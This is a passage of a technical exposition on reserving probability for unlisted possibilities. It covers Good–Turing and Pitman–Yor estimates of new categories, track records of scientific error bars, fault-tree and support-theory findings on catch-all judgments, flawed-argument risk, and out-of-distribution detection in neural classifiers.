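Setting σ = 0 gives back the Dirichlet process, with θ in the role of α.

| Method | Calculation | Chance of a new strain |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 40/1,000 | 4.0% |
| Dirichlet process, α = 35 | 35/(35 + 1,000) | 3.4% |
| Pitman–Yor process, θ = 10, σ = 0.3 | (10 + 0.3 × 120)/(10 + 1,000) | 4.6% |

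The three figures are close, but the Bayesian ones depend on their parameters. With θ at 10, the Pitman–Yor figure falls to 1% if σ is 0 and rises to 7% if σ is 0.5. However, the Bayesian formulas never give exactly zero as long as θ is positive, and they extend easily to later observations. If the office tests another 1,000 dishes, the expected chance that the next dish after those carries a new strain is 1.7% under the Dirichlet process and 2.8% under the Pitman–Yor process. The two priors' predictions differ more for that later dish than for the next one. Good and Toulmin's extension of the Good–Turing estimate addresses the same question, but it is an alternating series that can give absurd answers when the further sample is larger than the original.

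Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, prove that the Pitman–Yor and Good–Turing estimates agree in large samples. As *n* grows, θ becomes negligible and the Pitman–Yor chance of a new category approaches σ*k*/*n*. Under the same prior, the share of categories that have occurred exactly once approaches σ, so their number is close to σ*k* and the Good–Turing estimate also approaches σ*k*/*n*. In the inspector's data, a third of the strains occurred once, so the two estimates would roughly agree if σ were about one third.

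The proof requires σ to be strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the Dirichlet process. It also assumes that a Pitman–Yor process generated the category probabilities. So it explains why the two numbers tend to match, but it is not evidence that either is accurate for other kinds of population.

### What these estimates leave out

All three methods assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the restaurants change supplier, or the laboratory changes how it identifies strains, the 4% no longer applies, and no one could have predicted the change from the 1,000 results. The Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes include a probability for new categories but none for their own assumptions being false, so a designer can't use these figures as the reserve for the model being wrong.

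The same processes can also mislead when nobody can observe the categories directly. Biologists with genetic data from 216 impalas wanted to know how many distinct populations the animals came from. A *Dirichlet process mixture* treats each animal as a noisy draw from one of an unlimited number of hidden components, and infers which animals belong together. Its prior assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many components, so the hypothesis that there are exactly two has a prior probability of zero. Analysts instead count *clusters*, the components that have produced at least one observation so far.

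Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that the number of clusters these models infer is an unreliable estimate of the number of components, however much data there is. For example, if the data come from a mixture of four components, the posterior probability of four clusters does not converge to 1. The result holds for many kinds of component, including the bell curve, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalizes it.

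The cause is the prior on cluster sizes. For a given number of clusters, the probability of a set of sizes is proportional to 1 divided by their product. With 1,000 observations in two clusters, a split of 999 and 1 is therefore about 250 times as probable as an even split. Putting a single observation in its own cluster lowers a grouping's probability very little, so the posterior always gives some probability to groupings that do this. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from four components, the inferred groupings often contained tiny extra clusters beside the four large ones.

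They call this a misapplication of the model rather than a defect, since such mixtures are very good at estimating the overall distribution of the data. Putting a prior directly on the number of components makes estimates of that number consistent again. But they expect those estimates to be very inaccurate if the assumed shape of the components is wrong, as it usually is. A system designer who uses such a mixture may therefore get a small probability of an extra hidden cause simply because of the model's prior.

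### The record of published error bars

One can estimate how often a whole model fails by checking similar models against answers that later became known. Physics has an unusually long record of such checks. A physicist who measures the speed of light publishes a value with an error bar, which is in effect a hypothesis about how far off the value may be. The error bar covers the sources of error that the physicist thought of. Later, better measurements show how often physicists missed a source of error.

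Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compiled such a record in 1986. They counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. If errors followed the normal distribution, as physicists usually assume, this would happen 2% of the time. It happened 7% of the time among 306 estimates of particle properties. The rate ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%, across seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, summarize the range as about 10% to 40%.

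A simple calculation turns such a figure into a reserve. Let *r* be the share of measurements with an error source that nobody had listed, and *q* the chance that such a measurement lands outside the 98% range. Then

observed rate = (1 − *r*) × 2% + *r* × *q*

At the median rate of 14%, *r* is about 12% if every unlisted error is large enough to push the value outside (*q* = 1), and 25% if only half are. The record therefore suggests a reserve of at least 12% for a typical set of measurements, far above the inspector's 1%. For the particle properties, the minimum is about 5%.

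*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) studied a much larger collection, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than a given multiple of that uncertainty.

| Field | More than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
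| Expected under the normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically never |
| Medical trials | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

Moderate disagreements are several times as common as they should be, and extreme ones are tens of thousands of times as common or more. Physics and medicine do about equally well, and psychology looks similar. Bailey calculated the same ratio for 87 pairs of original and repeated psychology experiments, and 31% of the pairs differed by more than two units.

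No reasonable person would have listed some of the causes. During the first five years of a large electron–positron collider near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains might affect its measurements of a particle's mass. Better monitoring then showed unexplained changes in the machine's magnetic field. They were caused by current leaking from the electric railway, which flowed through the ground and along the collider's vacuum pipe.

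Bailey's data also help with choosing the catch-all's likelihood. The disagreements follow a regular pattern with a heavy tail. In nuclear physics, a disagreement of 10 units is about four times as rare as one of 5 units, whereas under the normal distribution it would be more than 10¹⁶ times as rare. A designer who models a measuring instrument could give the catch-all a similar heavy-tailed distribution. Its likelihood would then be based on a record of real failures, at least for failures that show up as a wrong number.

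Alexander Shlyakhter proposed a correction that keeps the normal distribution but assumes that the true standard deviation is larger than the reported one by an unknown factor. A parameter *u*, roughly the ratio of unsuspected errors to the ones that the forecaster allowed for, sets the typical size of this factor. When *u* is 0, the chance of an error of more than two reported standard deviations is the usual 5%. It rises to about 25% when *u* is 1, which suits physical and environmental measurements, and to almost 50% when *u* is 3, which suits forecasts of population and energy use. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 forecasts of American energy demand in 1990. The forecasts made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, but their stated ranges were also narrower, so surprises were just as common.

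The hardest part of using a track record is choosing one. A designer using Henrion and Fischhoff's data could defend reserving anything from 5% to more than 50%. The type of task seems to matter more than the reputation of the people doing it. Bailey separately examined six leading national laboratories. When they compared physical standards such as length and mass, extreme disagreements were fairly rare. In chemical analyses, such as measuring the amount of mercury in salmon, the same laboratories had tails about as heavy as other laboratories'.

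A track record can also look better than it should because the measurements are not independent. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed well but were about 17 kilometres per second too low. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that physicists share methods or check their work until it matches what they expect. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that values from different laboratories could differ by large multiples of their stated errors, even when each laboratory's repeated observations agreed closely. Recent agreement is therefore a weak reason to reserve only a little probability.

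### Fault trees and support theory

A new kind of system has no track record, so its designer may have to ask experts how likely it is that the list has left something out. People are poor at judging this. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested people with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to organize the ways a system can fail.

In one study, a group of participants saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many cases out of a given number belonged to each branch. A second group saw a "pruned" tree with three of the named branches missing. Problems from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have grown by the total the first group gave to the missing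 ones.

| Share of cases given to "all other problems" | Full tree | Pruned tree: correct transfer | Pruned tree: actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism missing | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system and engine missing | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Participants gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. When the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches were missing, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Deleting those three branches and scaling up the rest to total 100% would give almost exactly the same result, with 43% for the battery and 13% for "all other problems". The participants in effect behaved like a Bayesian who has no hypothesis for the missing causes. Car mechanics did better, but they raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

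Adding more detail to the branches had little effect on people's estimates, but splitting one branch into two made the problems it covered seem more important, even though the underlying causes were the same.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the underestimate. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure what the branch labels cover, and so count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If people fail to think of causes, the designer can ask them to write down more causes before they give a number. If they trust the tree too much, it may help more to tell them plainly that it is incomplete.

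Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account in 1994, which they called *support theory*. They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different ones. Each description A has a degree of support, *s*(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = *s*(A)/(*s*(A) + *s*(B))

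If A is split into separate parts A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

Support theory holds that people tend to judge an event more probable when its description spells out its parts, because this reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. "None of the above" spells out none of its parts, so the theory implies that people will usually give it too little probability.

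In one of their experiments, students judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Their average estimate was 58% when they were asked about natural causes as a whole, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the corresponding figures were 32% and 53%.

Tversky and Koehler also describe an experiment in which doctors at Stanford University read about a woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities to two named diagnoses and to "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other group's list included three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Leaving the three diagnoses unnamed therefore reduced the probability of the catch-all by more than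 a quarter, even among people with medical training.

Splitting the catch-all into parts and adding them up raises the estimate whether or not it was too low, so splitting as far as possible can make it less accurate. Natural causes accounted for about 92% of deaths at the time, so spelling them out moved the students closer to the truth. Unnatural causes accounted for about 8%, but spelling those out raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. A fairer procedure splits the catch-all and the listed hypotheses equally finely, though designers cannot fully split possibilities that nobody has thought of.

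Asking experts for a range instead of a probability has a similar problem. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value typically falls outside it in 20% to 45% of cases. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception, because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether each was right. An expert estimating a reserve has neither advantage. Where a relevant track record exists, it is probably better to start with an estimate based on that record and let the expert argue for changing it.

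### The chance that an argument is flawed

The size of the reserve matters most when a model gives an event a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report which concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

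P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument holds. P(not A) is the probability reserved for the whole argument failing, and P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe if it has failed.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. This makes the catastrophe about a thousand times as likely as the report concluded, and almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the report's estimate had been 10%, the same correction would hardly have changed it.

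One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of how often scientific arguments are seriously flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so Ord and his coauthors treat this range as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

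To make P(A) easier to estimate, they divide it into the chance that the background theory is adequate (T), the chance that the model is adequate given the theory (M), and the chance that the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had adequate theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced data in imperial units and another processed it as metric.

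Ord and his coauthors apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The possibility of a flaw then adds more risk than the published figure unless the chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 1 in 1.5 million. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth and the stars having survived so far, and observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it depended on further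 assumptions that could also be wrong.

For most estimates, doubt about the argument could lower the probability just as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For an event that a report considers nearly certain, the same doubt would lower the probability. The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. If there were a 90% chance that readers should ignore that argument and accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the overall probability would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

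P(X | not A) remains the weakest part of the calculation, like the catch-all's likelihood in the inspector's case. P(not A) is easier to reduce, by adding a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions and so can hold even if the first fails. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider used three such arguments about black holes. It argued first that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones whose damage we would see. Third, if they could shed it, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw have a one in a million chance of both being flawed if their flaws are independent, and as much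 as a 1 in 1,000 chance if they rest on the same mistake.

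## Recognising inputs that belong to no known class

A classifier's hypotheses are the classes in its training data, but any new input, such as a photo, may belong to none of them. An ordinary neural classifier reserves no probability for this case, because its last step divides all the probability among the known classes.

### Softmax's closed list

The network first computes a score for each class. A function called *softmax* then turns the *K* scores into probabilities:

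P(class *j*) = e^(score *j*) / (e^(score 1) + … + e^(score *K*))

Suppose a network that classifies photos as cat, dog or horse gives a photo scores of 6, 3 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The three probabilities add up to 100% whatever the photo shows. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs will return some value even for a picture of a pizza.

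Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so its probabilities don't show whether every class scored low. Scores of 1, −2 and −4 give exactly the same probabilities as 6, 3 and 1. The food inspector lost the same kind of information when she divided by P(E).

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class, so a threshold that rejects low-probability inputs would miss most of them. Other researchers had already generated "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but which networks assign to a class with near certainty.

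### Open-space risk

*Open-set recognition* is classification in which an input may belong to none of the classes used in training. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave it a formal definition. They started from the fact that a linear classifier divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", including points very far from any dog in the training data. They called the region far from the training data *open space*, and defined a classifier's *open-space risk* for a class as

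(volume of open space labelled as the class) / (total volume labelled as the class)

Both volumes are measured inside a large ball that contains the class's training examples. Suppose the inputs lie in a plane, the training dogs fill a disc of radius 1, and the large ball is a disc of radius 10. A classifier that labels half of the large disc "dog" covers 50 times the area of the training dogs, so its open-space risk is 98%. If it accepted only a disc of radius 1.1 around the training dogs, the risk would be 17%.

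A classifier could eliminate open-space risk by rejecting every input, so Scheirer and colleagues defined the task as minimizing a weighted sum of that risk and the error on the training data. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first and labels an input "dog" only if it falls between the two.

Open-space risk is a ratio of volumes, so it doesn't depend on where unknown inputs are likely to appear. A raccoon may lie close to the dogs, and most of the space far from them may contain no real photos. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledged that a more precise definition would need probabilities for the unknown classes, which nobody has.

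### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, adds an "unknown" class to a network that somebody has already trained. The preparation has three steps for each known class:

1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, and average their lists of scores.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in their main experiment).

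The fitted curve converts any distance into a probability *w* that the input is an outlier for that class. The network then handles a new input as follows:

1. Find *w* for each of the highest-scoring classes (the top ten in their experiment).
2. Move part of each of these classes' scores to "unknown". The part is *w* times a weight that falls with rank, from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth.
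3. Apply softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The paper's text describes the correct calculation, but its printed formula has the Weibull term the wrong way round and would move the most score for the most typical inputs.

In the three-class example, let the weights be ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Suppose the photo is unlike the training cats (*w* = 0.9) and somewhat unlike the training dogs (*w* = 0.5). The cat class then loses 6 × ⅔ × 0.9 = 3.6 and the dog class loses 3 × ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.5, so "unknown" gets 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1.

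| Class | Original score | Softmax | Revised score | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 94.7% | 2.4 | 12.8% |
| Dog | 3 | 4.7% | 2.5 | 14.1% |
| Horse | 1 | 0.6% | 1 | 3.2% |
| Unknown | none | none | 4.1 | 69.9% |

The 70% isn't a posterior for the catch-all, because nobody specified a prior and the figure depends on the overall level of the scores, which has no effect on softmax. If we subtract 5 from every original score and keep the same values of *w*, the softmax column stays the same, but "unknown" falls to 43% and cat rises to 50%. The network would then accept the photo as a cat unless the threshold was above 50%.

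Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on the image classifier AlexNet with 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 belonged to the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 came from 360 other classes, and 15,000 were fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than softmax without one. It worked very well on fooling images, which raise the score of one class without raising those of related classes. It often failed when the unknown class was closely related to a known one, such as another kind of shark. OpenMax also has settings that must be chosen, and Bendale and Boult suggested using a sample of unknown images to choose them.

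### Thresholds on confidence

Later research was mostly called *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. This is broader than recognising inputs from unknown classes. A photo of a dog in thick fog may be out of distribution even though "dog" is still the right answer.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a random unknown input as less familiar than a random known one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

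The simplest detector flags an input when its highest softmax probability is low. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, showed that this baseline worked better than was commonly thought. They trained small networks on some of the classes in standard datasets and used the remaining classes as unknowns. Across datasets and training methods, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC, a measure of how well the detector separates known from unknown inputs. For larger networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

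They also improved the baseline by training it longer and on more varied versions of the images, and by using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability, which keeps the overall level that softmax discards. The improved baseline beat the best published methods on four of six benchmarks, so much of the apparent progress from specialized methods had come from comparing them with poorly trained baselines. Improving ordinary accuracy is a sensible first step for a designer, but accuracy and detection can be highly correlated even when every network in the comparison detects unknown classes poorly.

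Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach because a confidence score reflects uncertainty about which known label is right, not whether any of them is. They tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images. On average, confidence-based methods also accepted more than 60% of the unknown images. These methods can also mistake known images for unknown ones. Photos that contain several known objects get low confidence because more than one label is correct, and the AUROC for telling these photos from unknown ones was only about 0.6.

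The objection also applies to Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their parameters. They represent uncertainty only within the list of known classes. Seeing more cats and dogs reduces their uncertainty about the parameters, but it doesn't make a pizza any less likely to appear as an input. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, more training data made detection of such inputs worse.

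### Distance and density

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. This fails when the network has not learned the features that separate the new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in its features, and a standard distance method reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

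A third option is to train a generative model, which learns a probability density over whole images, and reject any image with a low density. This seems closest to the Bayesian ideal, since the density is the image's likelihood under the model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this method can fail completely. They trained a generative model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photos of house numbers. They measured the fit in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

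| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Items of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood in both cases. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference in the first row is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the variance of the images.

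An input can have a high likelihood under a model and still be an obvious anomaly. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 10¹¹ times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would doubt the 70% hypothesis, because under it nearly all the probability belongs to the vast number of sequences that mix heads and tails.

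The density is also only half of what a detector needs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out why the best possible score for an input *x* is the ratio

P(*x* | unknown source) / P(*x* | known source)

A generative model estimates the denominator. The numerator is the catch-all's likelihood, the same number the inspector had to guess. A better estimate of the denominator alone can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the known inputs flags extreme values on both sides, although those on the left are almost certainly known. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, detects unknown inputs better because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie.

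### Training on sample outliers

A designer can supply the missing numerator by collecting examples of unknown inputs. One method adds an extra class for these examples. Another, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given one of these examples. Both methods replace the catch-all with the more specific hypothesis that future unknown inputs will resemble the collected ones.

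Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained with an extra class for unknown inputs could recognise new kinds of them. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks for new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which were very unlike the sample outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. This training can help a system that meets the same few kinds of irrelevant input every day, but a self-driving car will keep meeting new kinds.

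### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that some of these failures are unavoidable with any algorithm. They called detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on known classes can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error, given enough data, for every combination of known and unknown inputs under consideration. No algorithm can do this if all combinations are allowed.

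The simplest obstacle is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of known inputs and 40% of unknown ones fall in the same region, where nothing distinguishes them. If 1% of all inputs are unknown, the region contains about 25 known inputs for every unknown one, so the best rule accepts everything in it. If half are unknown, the region contains four unknown inputs for every known one, so the best rule rejects everything in it. The best rule switches from accepting to rejecting when the unknown share passes 20%, but training data from known classes contain no information about that share.

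*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the paper, proves similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of unknown inputs. That share is therefore not the only difficulty. Detection can also be impossible when known and unknown inputs never overlap, because a finite sample doesn't show where the known region ends. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a detector that works in every case, but they prove that detection is learnable under some more restrictive conditions.

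Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even for an algorithm that can use any decision rule. But detection becomes learnable if unknown inputs are always at least some fixed distance from known ones, because the algorithm can then accept only inputs within that distance of a training example. If the known region is also limited in size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. The designer still has to assume such a gap, and a new kind of shark may be closer to known inputs than that assumption allows.

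### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The field now has large shared benchmarks, such as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. New methods still appear regularly, but no method is best everywhere. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its own method does well on average but is not the best on every dataset, and it describes several competitors as biased towards particular datasets.

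Larger and more varied training data help. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and Das (2025) compared three pretrained image networks on CIFAR-10. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, separated known from unknown classes best. But Li and colleagues found that even a very large network pretrained on internet images left an error of more than 5% on a difficult ImageNet test. No detector using that network's features could have removed this error, because the features of known and unknown images overlapped.

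Detectors can do much worse on data other than everyday photos. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings for networks that predict the properties of materials. Every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The best had a mean AUROC of 0.531, and even the supervised comparison reached only 0.554.

Vision-language models such as CLIP also make "unknown" harder to define. They can match an image to almost any phrase, so they may recognise a class that is missing from a particular task's list. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, therefore define the boundary between known and unknown separately for each model. A model recognises a concept in an image if its similarity score for the image and the phrase exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that only about 5% of unrelated background images would exceed it for any phrase on the paper's list.

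They tested 37 models on 553 concepts, including fictional objects, recent products of a changing world and objects seen from unusual angles. Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 images, and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Newer models were not consistently better:

| Release year | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
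| 2023 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

These figures measure how much a model can recognize, not whether it would decline to answer when it recognizes nothing (a later section covers tests that offer "none of the above"). A model can also fail to recognize an image whose class it knows. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 40,000 pairs of unusual images and categories, and found that vision-language models did notably worse on them even when the categories were common.

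Some benchmark scores are wrong because the test is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a test on scanned documents in which a detector scored 0.326, well below chance. The test treated memos as an unknown class, but they had been in the training data, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes a score that was too high, in a simulated moon landing. One detector scored 0.812 on runs in which nothing had changed, when the test labelled the later part of each run as abnormal. With comparisons at matching times, the detector's overall score on the benchmark was 0.539.

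Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods and found that some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing which examples to label next and identifying avoidable errors require different scores, so a designer should test a detector on the decision it will support.

### From a flag to a probability

Even a good detector is easy to misread. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% belong to no known class. Its detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

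- correct flags: 100 × 70% = 70
- false flags: 9,900 × 5% = 495

Only 70 of the 565 flags, or about 12%, are right. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in odds. Before the flag, the odds that an input is unknown are 1 to 99. A flag is 14 times as likely for an unknown input as for a known one (70% divided by 5%), so the odds become 14 to 99.

The same detector is much more trustworthy where unknown inputs are common:

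| Share of inputs that are unknown | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 500 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 10% | 700 | 450 | 61% |
| 37.5% | 2,625 | 313 | 89% |

The last row uses the share of unknown and fooling images in Bendale and Boult's test set. AUROC would be the same in all four rows, because it depends only on how the detector ranks known inputs against unknown ones. A high AUROC on a benchmark therefore doesn't show how often the detector's flags will be correct in use.

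To turn a detector's score into a probability that an input is unknown, the designer needs a prior estimate of the share of inputs that are unknown, and needs to know how much more often unknown inputs get that score than known ones do. Methods such as the Good–Turing estimate can supply the share if the system's inputs resemble past ones. False flags are easy to count on known data, but the designer can measure the detection rate only on whatever unknown inputs are available for testing. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the unknown inputs in testing, then in use receives 100 unknown inputs and wrongly flags 495 known ones. If it still catches 70% of the unknown inputs, 70 of its 565 flags are right, or 12%. If the real unknown inputs look more like known classes and it catches only 20% of them, 20 of 515 flags are right, or 4%.

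Many flags taken together can be informative even when each one is probably wrong. If all 10,000 inputs belonged to known classes, we would expect 500 flags, give or take about 22. A total of 565 is about three standard deviations too high, which suggests that a class is missing from the list. But a false-flag rate of 5.65% instead of 5% would produce the same total, and a new camera that takes slightly darker pictures of the same cats and dogs might be enough to raise the rate that much.

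## Noticing that every listed hypothesis fails

An excess of flags can suggest that a classifier's list is incomplete. A system whose hypotheses assign probabilities to the data can look for more general signs, but its posteriors won't show them, because they always add up to 100% across the listed hypotheses. After five positive strips, the food inspector's posterior for the 20% infection rate was 99.99997%, and it would have looked no different if the hypothesis had been true.

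*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a case in which the posteriors never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only "70% heads" and "30% heads", with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. After 100 tosses, a surplus of 10 either way is typical, which gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for one of the false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus of 100 gives about 10³⁷ to 1. The surplus keeps wandering between positive and negative values, so the system will be almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and will keep switching forever.

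### Gelman and Shalizi on checking from outside

The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking a model lies outside Bayesian updating. They distinguish a scientist from the "Bayesian agent" that the scientist uses, which is in effect software with a fixed list of hypotheses that learns only through Bayes' theorem. The agent assigns probability 1 to the exact truth being on its list, but the scientist usually believes it isn't. They compare the scientist, who has to check the agent's model against the data, to the employer in the principal–agent problem from economics, who has to monitor an employee whose interests differ.

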